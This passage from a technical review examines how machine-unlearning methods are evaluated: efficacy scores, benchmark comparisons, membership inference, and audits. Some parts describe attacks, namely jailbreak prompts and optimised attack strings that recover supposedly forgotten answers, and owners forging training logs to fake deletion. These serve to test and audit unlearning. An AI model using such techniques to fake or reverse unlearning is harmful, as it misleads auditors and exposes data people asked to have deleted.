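| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% | 0.91 |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% | 0.86 |
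| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% | 0.59 |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.90 |

A membership inference attack had almost the same success rate on Unroll as on the retrained model, but this test found a large difference between them. The F1 column shows that the test didn't work on the Sparsity model, so that model's 54% should be ignored.

The test clearly detects something about training, but it probably isn't dependence between examples. HSIC is meant for data that come in natural pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person. Nothing pairs the fifth image in one half with the fifth image in the other, and the shuffling would destroy any pairing that existed. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the formula reduces to

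$$\frac{(1-\bar k_1)(1-\bar k_2)}{n-1},$$

where $\bar k_1$ and $\bar k_2$ are the average similarities between different images within each half. No term compares an image in one half with an image in the other. With 500 images per half, the value is 0.00072 if the average similarity is 0.4 and 0.00050 if it is 0.5. A high value therefore means that the features within each half are spread out.

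The paper's proof has a related gap. It splits the covariance between the halves into four terms and drops three because the halves are independent samples, but the same reasoning would remove the fourth.

Spread is still a plausible sign of training, since networks learn to push the classes in their training data apart. The results on retrained models hold whatever the explanation, but the explanation affects when the test is reliable. An unlearning method that squeezes all the features together could make the forget set look unseen if the training reference stays more spread out. Class-wise forgetting would be a bigger problem because images of a single class have similar features, so the test could classify them as unseen even in the original model. Zhang and colleagues designed the test for random subsets, and they acknowledge that it may also pick up general forgetting as a network's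 features drift.

An ordinary distance between feature distributions can perform about as well as the HSIC test, but it needs larger samples. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed and samples of 2,000 images, the Wasserstein distance reached an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the HSIC test. With 400 images, it reached 0.52, compared with 0.88 for the HSIC test.

### How much a small set of measurements can reveal

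All these scores reduce a model's behaviour to a few numbers. Luo, Yin and colleagues asked how many measurements an evaluator needs to recognise every possible deletion in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026).

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and retraining without each one in turn gives $n$ models. The evaluator describes every model by the same $d$ measurements. For each example, a linear score (a weighted sum of the measurements) should be at least $a$ if that example is missing and between $-b$ and $b$ if a different one is. Write $\rho=b/a$ for the largest false response relative to a true one. The theorem states that

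$$d\ \ge\ r\ \ge\ \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2},$$

where $r$ is the rank of the measurements, meaning the number that aren't redundant.

If false responses must be exactly zero, the evaluator needs one independent measurement per example. For 256 examples, allowing false responses up to a tenth the size of a true one lowers the minimum from 256 measurements to 73. As the number of examples $n$ grows, this bound levels off at $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest allowed ratio of a false response to a true one. However, a second bound keeps growing in proportion to $\log n$ for a fixed $\rho$ below one half.

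The proof arranges the scores in a square table, with a row for each deletion and a column for each example. A table with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere must have high rank, but a table computed from $d$ measurements has rank at most $d$. The same argument applies to any subset of the examples, so it also limits how many of them can have such selective scores. With 30 independent measurements and $\rho=0.1$, at most 42 of 256 examples can.

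Luo and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't limit the share of deletions an evaluator can detect. If one deletion always scored 1 and every other deletion always scored 0.77, a threshold at 0.9 would separate them perfectly. Small gaps cause errors only when there is noise. The theorem also assumes exact retraining, linear scores and one shared set of measurements. A score that queries the forgotten image can avoid the limit because it uses a different measurement for each request.

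The choice of measurement can matter, as Luo and colleagues showed with an artificial task. They trained a small model to generate each of 256 colour–shape pairs equally often, then retrained it without each pair in turn. An evaluator received 1,020 outputs from a model. A pair counted as covered if the evaluator detected its deletion at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every other deletion. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately covered none of the pairs, while those that counted colour–shape pairs in the same outputs covered all 256. Removing either the red circle or the red triangle makes red slightly rarer, so a drop in red does not identify which pair was deleted.

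Real images gave a less extreme result. The researchers retrained image classifiers without single photographs and looked for a change in the network's response to each missing one. For 7.8% of the photographs, they could detect the deletion only by looking at features beyond the 36 directions that the classifier's outputs depend on. One of these showed a cocker spaniel. Its deletion became detectable with 256 directions, but with 384 or more the false-alarm rate rose above the 5% limit. They could not detect the deletion of one bulldog photograph with any number of directions tested. These cases rest on a single retrained model per photograph, so they don't give reliable detection rates.

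When a score is computed without a retrained model, an unchanged value is weak evidence about any particular deletion, because even exact retraining can leave the chosen measurements almost unchanged. ZRF and RF-JSD use only the network's outputs, and RF-JSD also averages over each class, so both can miss changes in the network's internal features. Measuring more features can help, but it can also add noise.

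Partial forgetting is harder still to detect. If a person asks for records 1 and 2 to be deleted, a score that responds only to record 1 will pass every comparison with models that lack two unrelated records, but it will fail when the comparison includes a model that lacks records 1 and 3. In a test with 16 records, Luo and colleagues looked for linear scores whose false responses were no more than 25% of the true one. Such scores existed for all 120 possible pairs when the comparisons involved only unrelated deletions, but for none when they included partial ones. Validation of a retrain-free score should therefore include models retrained with only part of the forget set removed, as well as the original and fully retrained models, because an approximate method may well forget only part of the set.

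## When scores can be compared across unlearning methods

Few efficacy scores have been tested on models that lack only part of the forget set. The usual, easier test is to train some models on the target data and others without it, then check whether the score separates the two groups. A score that fails this test is no use for comparing unlearning methods, but one that passes may still rank the methods in the wrong order.

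### Models with a known history

*OpenUnlearning* tested twelve scores for language models this way, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the 400 forget-set questions in the 10% version of TOFU. It trained 30 models on text containing the facts about the forgotten authors and 30 on similar text without them. The text for the first group gave the facts in different forms, such as biographies, question–answer pairs and paraphrases, so a score that responds to only one wording should do badly.

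The team measures faithfulness by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If a higher score means more knowledge, the AUC is the probability that a random model from the first group outscores a random model from the second. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

Robustness concerns what happens after a score has classed an unlearned model as having forgotten. From about 400 unlearned models, the team kept those that the score classed this way and that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. They then altered these models in two ways:

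- Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, here with 4 bits each. This adds no information about the authors, so if the score now detects the forgotten facts, its earlier verdict was probably wrong.
- Relearning trains the model on the forget set again, and gives a retrained model the same training for comparison. If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.5 and the retrained model's by 0.2, the robustness is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, because the faster recovery suggests that the score had missed something.

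Both figures stop at 1. The overall result is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so a weakness in either pulls it down.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended the test to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. It also changed the robustness formulas. The old formulas penalised a score only when apparent knowledge rose, so a score that fell because quantisation made the model write worse text could still get the maximum robustness rating. The new formulas penalise changes in both directions. If relearning raises the unlearned model's score by 0.2 and the retrained model's by 0.5, the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.57.

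The table shows results from both studies. It leaves out four membership inference scores that Lee and colleagues rescaled against a retrained model.

| Score | Faithfulness, 2025 | Robustness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Robustness, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
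| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
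| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | – | – | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fisher information | – | – | – | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CKA | – | – | – | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

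Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. It ranked first among the twelve original scores both times, but much of the remaining order depended on the formulas. ROUGE, which counts words shared with the correct answer, fell sharply when Lee and colleagues penalised changes in both directions.

Small differences in faithfulness mean little, because an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 30 models in each group. The faithfulness of exact memorisation, the share of an answer's tokens that a model predicts correctly, dropped from 0.90 in one study to 0.82 in another with the same dataset and number of models.

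The Fisher measure in the table compares a model's parameter sensitivity with a retrained model's, using only the top 0.1% of weights, and is different from Becker and Liebig's score. It separated the groups poorly even with the retrained model as a reference. CKA, which compares the geometry of two models' features, also separated them poorly.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues' own score, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), tests whether the original model can still use what the unlearned model computes. It relies on activation patching, which means running a model on some text and replacing its hidden states at one layer with another model's hidden states for the same text.

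For a question whose answer is "historical fiction", the procedure starts by patching the retrained model's hidden states into the original model, one layer at a time. Write $r_\ell$ for the resulting fall in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens at layer $\ell$. A large fall means that the original model's states at that layer held something that the retrained model's lack. The same procedure with the unlearned model's states gives a fall of $u_\ell$. The score for the question is

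$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell r_\ell\,\mathrm{clip}(u_\ell/r_\ell,\,0,\,1)}{\sum_\ell r_\ell},$$

where the sums cover only layers with $r_\ell$ above 0.05, and "clip" replaces ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. If two layers have $r$ of 0.5 and 1.5, and $u$ of 0.1 and 0.9, the score is $(0.1+0.9)/2.0$, or 0.5. Zero means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that patching does as much harm as it does with the retrained model.

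The logit lens is a simpler method that converts each layer's hidden states directly into word predictions. For one model trained to answer "I don't know", it gave an erasure score of 0.80 for the answer "historical fiction", while UDS gave only 0.21. Unlearning had shifted the model's hidden states so that the direct conversion no longer worked, but the original model's later layers could still extract the answer from them.

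That also suggests a weakness of UDS. An unlearning method could distort the hidden states so much that the original model can't use them, while the unlearned model's later layers still can. The score would then be high even though the knowledge remains. Patching also assumes that the models represent text in similar ways. This is reasonable for TOFU, where all the models start from the same pretrained weights, but it would be harder to justify for networks trained from different random weights.

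### Faithful, robust, and still possibly wrong about order

In October 2026, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran a similar test on thirteen scores for a model that answers questions about images. Faithfulness and robustness came apart:

| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.991 | 0.804 |
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 |
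| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.986 |

Fill-in-the-blank accuracy hardly changes under stress, but this robustness is of little use because the score barely distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that didn't. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best overall result. The truth ratio was very faithful but fragile in the text studies and is close to the opposite here, so a score's reliability in one setting is a poor guide to its reliability in another.

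All three studies measure faithfulness on models that either were trained on the target data or never saw it, but an unlearning method usually produces something in between. Suppose a score gives 0.9 to every model with any trace of the data and 0.1 to every model with none. Its AUC is 1, but it gives the same value to a model that kept 80% of the knowledge and one that kept 20%. Tests on normally trained models also don't show how a score behaves on a broken model.

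Lee and colleagues partly fill this gap. They computed UDS for models that had trained on all the TOFU authors except some of the forget set:

| Share of the forget set never seen | UDS, 1B model | UDS, 3B model | UDS, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The order is right at every size. But UDS is an average over questions, and each model had either seen a given question or not. A score that gave 0 to each seen question and 1 to each unseen one would produce 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The check therefore shows that UDS roughly counts missing examples, but not that it can distinguish an example a method has half erased from one it has three-quarters erased.

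### Direction, damage and overshoot

Unlearning methods change a model's weights in different ways, and these differences can affect a score, as with the reversed Fisher scores of amnesiac unlearning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reports another case in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The study applied six methods at three learning rates and compared each resulting model with the original and a retrained one. Of the resulting models, 170 still worked well on the retain set. Compared with the original, 132 of these had accuracies closer to the retrained model's, but 159 had internal activations farther from the retrained model's.

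The best reply is that how a method reaches its result doesn't matter if the score measures how close that result is to retraining. The comparison should include the original model as a "do nothing" entry, because a ranking of unlearning methods alone would hide that a method scores worse than no unlearning. Khan and colleagues' activation result shows that two models can match on two accuracy figures and still differ greatly, but it doesn't prove that knowledge remains, since activation distance also grows with the size of any edit.

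Damage to a model can be mistaken for forgetting even more easily. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score (0.881), but the model's general ability had fallen from 0.421 to 0.066. An attacker can't recover much from a model that can hardly answer anything. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a language model that repeated words such as "always" after gradient ascent.

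Excluding broken models from a comparison helps, and it can reverse the conclusion. Khan and colleagues counted 64 of their 234 models as collapsed because accuracy on the retain set had fallen below 70%. Among these, lower forget-set accuracy correlated almost perfectly with a greater distance from the retrained model's accuracies. Among the other 170, lower forget-set accuracy tended to mean a smaller distance. A cut-off still admits moderately damaged models, so two methods are easier to compare when their models have similar general ability than when both merely pass the cut-off.

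A method can also overshoot without breaking the model. *OpenUnlearning* compared eight methods on a combined forgetting score, where a higher score means the model retains less knowledge, and a privacy score based on membership inference.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
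| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Gradient difference forgets the most by the measure in the first column, but it goes so far past the retrained model that an attacker can easily identify the forget set.

In a starker example, the original model scored 0.687 on Chen and colleagues' composite measure of forgetting and the retrained model scored 0.696, a difference of 0.009. Gradient difference again scored highest, at 0.781, about ten times as far from the original model's score as the retrained model's was. A reader who assumes higher is better would conclude that gradient difference forgets best, even though correct unlearning would barely change the score.

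When the retrained model is the target, methods should be ranked by how far their scores are from its score, whether above or below. UDS can't support this ranking because it scores every result beyond the retrained model's as 1.

### Finding a zero

Many scores have no fixed value that indicates perfect forgetting. Khan and colleagues measured how well a membership inference attack could distinguish the forget set from unseen questions. In one setting, the attack scored 0.19 on the retrained model and 0.01 on the original. Ranking these models by lowest score would favor the original, which had forgotten nothing.

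This can happen because an attack may misjudge the same examples every time, as Cadet and colleagues found. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, solve the problem by making examples trade places. They describe evaluation as a game. Somebody splits the data at random into a retain set, a forget set $F$ and an equally large test set $T$ that takes no part in training. An attacker examines the unlearned model and says whether given examples come from $F$ or $T$. The attacker's advantage averages over the set $\mathcal S$ of all such splits:

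$$\mathrm{Adv}=\Big|\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\big[P_s(\text{answer is }F\mid \text{data from }F)-P_s(\text{answer is }F\mid \text{data from }T)\big]\Big|.$$

Suppose an attack on a retrained model labels image A as forgotten 90% of the time and image B 30% of the time. If A is in the forget set and B is in the test set, the attack seems to have a 60-point advantage. Swapping the two images doesn't change the retrained model, because the retain set stays the same, but the difference becomes −60 points. The average advantage is therefore zero, and Tu and colleagues prove that this holds for every attacker against retraining.

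If an unlearning method raises A's rate to 95% when A is the forgotten image, and B's to 40% when B is, the two differences are 65 and −50 points, which average to an advantage of 7.5 points. This figure reflects only what training and unlearning added. Running every split is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues propose the SWAP test, a version that takes less computation and keeps the symmetry.

The quality score is one minus the advantage of the best possible attacker. An evaluator can try only some attackers, so the measured quality is an upper limit on the true quality. A ruined network can get a perfect score, as it can with U-LiRA.

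Fixed values at both ends of a scale aren't enough to show that one method forgot twice as much as another. UDS has fixed values for the original and retrained models, but a score of 0.5 could mean that half the questions are fully erased or that all are half erased. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.62 while every other type stayed below 0.05, so the overall score of 0.08 described neither group.

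### Tuning to the test

A method can score well because its developers optimised it for the score, as with COLA and the leading entries in the 2023 competition. Evaluators can also raise a method's score by choosing which version to report. Chen and colleagues picked the version of each method with the best average of forgetting and general ability, using the same evaluation data on which they then reported results. All ten methods had this advantage, but a method with more settings to vary could gain more from it.

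Which method scores best can depend on the settings chosen. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a different method came closest to the retrained accuracies at each of the three learning rates. For one model and dataset, at the lowest rate, ranking the six methods by low forget-set accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by closeness to retraining. At the highest rate, it gave the exact reverse order. When Lee and colleagues included UDS in choosing settings for NPO, they selected a higher learning rate, and NPO's UDS rose by 0.199.

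A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget and judges the result with a score that wasn't used for tuning. *OpenUnlearning* allowed 27 trials per method and selected settings by forgetting and general ability. No method was tuned directly for privacy, so the privacy scores provide a separate check.

### Privacy and knowledge

A method can score well on removing knowledge but very poorly on hiding the deletion. UNDIAL, which trains a language model on its own outputs after lowering the scores of the answers to be forgotten, had the highest UDS, 0.871, in Lee and colleagues' comparison of eight methods. But its combined membership inference score was 0.091, where 1 would match the retrained model, and only IdkNLL did worse. Khan and colleagues also found no reliable correlation between membership inference and distance from the retrained model's accuracies. Similarly, forget-set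 accuracy did not track forgetting quality in the competition.

Averaging the scores doesn't resolve the conflict between them. *OpenUnlearning* used a harmonic mean that put SimNPO first, but reports that other ways of combining the same results gave very different rankings. Lee and colleagues suggest adding UDS to the privacy part of the total, which made NPO and SimNPO swap places. A combined score depends on someone's priorities, so the parts have to stay separate to show which method forgot more.

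### Identical weights from different data

Kurmanji and colleagues mention the objection that different data can lead to the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) develop it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, arguing that no property of the weights can therefore show whether a model has unlearned an example.

A training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a batch holds two examples with gradients of 0.2 and 0.6, and someone asks the model's owner to delete the second. A batch with gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 would have produced the same step. A dishonest owner with a full training log could replace every batch in the log that contained the deleted example with a matching one, keep the weights unchanged and claim that the model never trained on it. Thudi and colleagues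 call this forging.

Large batches make it easier to reproduce a training step without the target example. If the gradients of individual examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, that average lies within a distance $\eta$ of the overall mean with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/(b\eta^2)$. For $\sigma^2=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and batches of 1,000, this bound is 90%, so most batches produce nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on MNIST by drawing random batches that excluded the target image and keeping the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the weights after the step differed by about one millionth.

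Some researchers conclude that the same model can count as both unlearned and not unlearned, so unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the model. If they are right, no score computed from one set of weights can certify that a deletion took place.

Some later work disputes how practical forging is. Each step in a forged log only has to be plausible by itself, within a tolerance. Training on the substitute batches could produce a different model, because small errors can grow from step to step. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) report in *The Measure of Deception* that Baluta and colleagues found exact forging infeasible for this reason, and that Suliman and colleagues found forged batches usually cause larger errors than ordinary randomness in training.

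Dixit and colleagues also prove that matching examples are rare. The volume of inputs whose gradient matches a target within a tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts the volume by a factor of at least 100,000. An auditor could therefore catch many forgeries by setting a strict tolerance, but it can't be zero because of ordinary numerical noise.

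Thudi and colleagues' conclusion is less of an obstacle to comparing methods than it sounds, because the evaluator trains the models and knows which data each one used, so nobody has to infer a model's history from its weights. If a method is a procedure, the evaluator can estimate a property of that procedure from scores over many runs. Even if one original model and one retrained model have the same weights, the distributions of original and retrained models can still differ. If the distributions were equal, the example would have left no detectable trace, and it would be correct to leave the original model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues note that carefully chosen batches could make the distributions equal, but an evaluator can rule this out by fixing the retraining procedure in advance.

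Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate the $\varepsilon$ of an unlearning method. In each run, they divide some candidate data into batches, train on a random half of the batches together with the retain set, and then unlearn that half. An auditor uses the unlearned model to guess which batches were used in training, and may abstain on some. If the method were exact, about half the guesses would be correct. The number of correct guesses over many runs gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ at a stated confidence level.

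On CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare text, methods with a formal guarantee had very small bounds, while methods without one, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning, often had bounds above 50. This is strong evidence that the procedures differ, which results from a single model could not provide.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the highest bound an audit can reach depends on its design, so two values of $\varepsilon$ are comparable only if they come from the same kind of audit. In the 2023 competition, $\hat\varepsilon$ couldn't exceed 6.24. Guessing the status of 100 batches at once involves about $10^{29}$ possible answers, so a run of correct guesses can support a much higher bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues recommend fewer, larger batches for methods with guarantees, which lowers the maximum.

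*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for checking that a company ran the unlearning procedure. The server produces a cryptographic proof that it executed the method correctly and that the deleted example isn't in the new training set. The protocol works for retraining and also for amnesiac unlearning, but a valid proof establishes only which method ran, so the method's effect on the network still has to be measured separately.

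### Checking the evaluation first

A comparison can fail before any method has run. Khan and colleagues therefore propose three checks, and all three caught real problems.

1. The original model must have learned the forget set. They require its accuracy there to be at least 15 points above the retrained model's, with retain-set accuracies within 3 points of each other and no duplicate questions across the two sets. One dataset had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forget set into the retain set.
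2. The scoring rule must distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A lenient rule that looked for the correct letter anywhere in a reply gave an untrained model 87%. When they told the rule that a wrong letter was correct, it still gave 84%.
3. The training code must do what it should. Correct code raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points beyond any general improvement. With a mistake in which tokens counted towards the loss, the figure was −4, but the run finished without an error message.

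The 15-point minimum is a judgement, but a sensible one. With 100 questions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. On MLLMU-Bench, which Chen and colleagues also used, Khan and colleagues' original model scored only 12.7 points higher than the retrained one, and that gap is too small to rank several methods whose scores fall between the two.

An evaluation can also add information to a model and make it look as if the information was already there. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about the other invented authors, although it had not been trained on any information about them. The questions must share patterns that help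 with guessing. When an unlearned model improves after training on the retain set, part of that improvement may have the same cause.

Their second case is an attack that adds an optimised string of 100 tokens to each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the string can hold about 1,500 bits. Answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the answers could fit in the string. But the attackers used fewer than ten questions to build it, so it seems unlikely that it held most of the answers. In a more informative control experiment, Feng and colleagues built a string using a model overfitted to the test questions and gave it to an ordinary Llama model that had undergone no unlearning. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

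They recommend adding as little information as possible during evaluation and testing the tasks people will use the model for. The attack nearly restored the original accuracy when the model had to pick a multiple-choice letter, but helped little when the model had to write out an answer. Also running every attack on a retrained model would show how much of the recovery comes from the attack itself. The relearning test in *OpenUnlearning* already includes that control.

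### When "A forgot more than B" holds

A difference in score supports the claim that method A forgot more than method B under these conditions:

- Both methods ran on the same original models and forget set, and the difference is larger than the variation between training seeds.
- The original and retrained models differ clearly on the score. Otherwise there is nothing to measure.
- Both unlearned models still work, and about equally well.
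- Both scores lie between the original's and the retrained model's. Beyond the retrained value, a further change may be damage or overshoot.
- The score puts models with known amounts of missing data in the right order, and it doesn't mistake the side effects of either method for forgetting.
- Both methods had the same chance to tune, and a score that neither was tuned on agrees.
- The claim names what the model forgot, whether the influence of particular examples or a body of knowledge, and whether the evidence comes from outputs or from internal features.

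Published results rarely meet all of these conditions, but some come much closer than others. The *OpenUnlearning* comparison supports the claim that SimNPO removed more of the forget set's influence than IdkNLL. SimNPO had a forgetting score of 0.32 and IdkNLL 0.08, on a scale where the original model had 0 and the retrained model 0.31, and both kept at least 93% of their general ability. SimNPO also did better on the privacy scores, which the team didn't use for tuning, and on UDS in Lee and colleagues' separate experiments, where it scored 0.739 and IdkNLL 0.251. The main thing missing is a measure of variation across training seeds.

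Gradient difference's forgetting score was three times as high as SimNPO's, but the same comparison doesn't show that it forgot more. SimNPO reached the retrained model's level, while gradient difference went far beyond that level and lost a fifth of the model's general ability.
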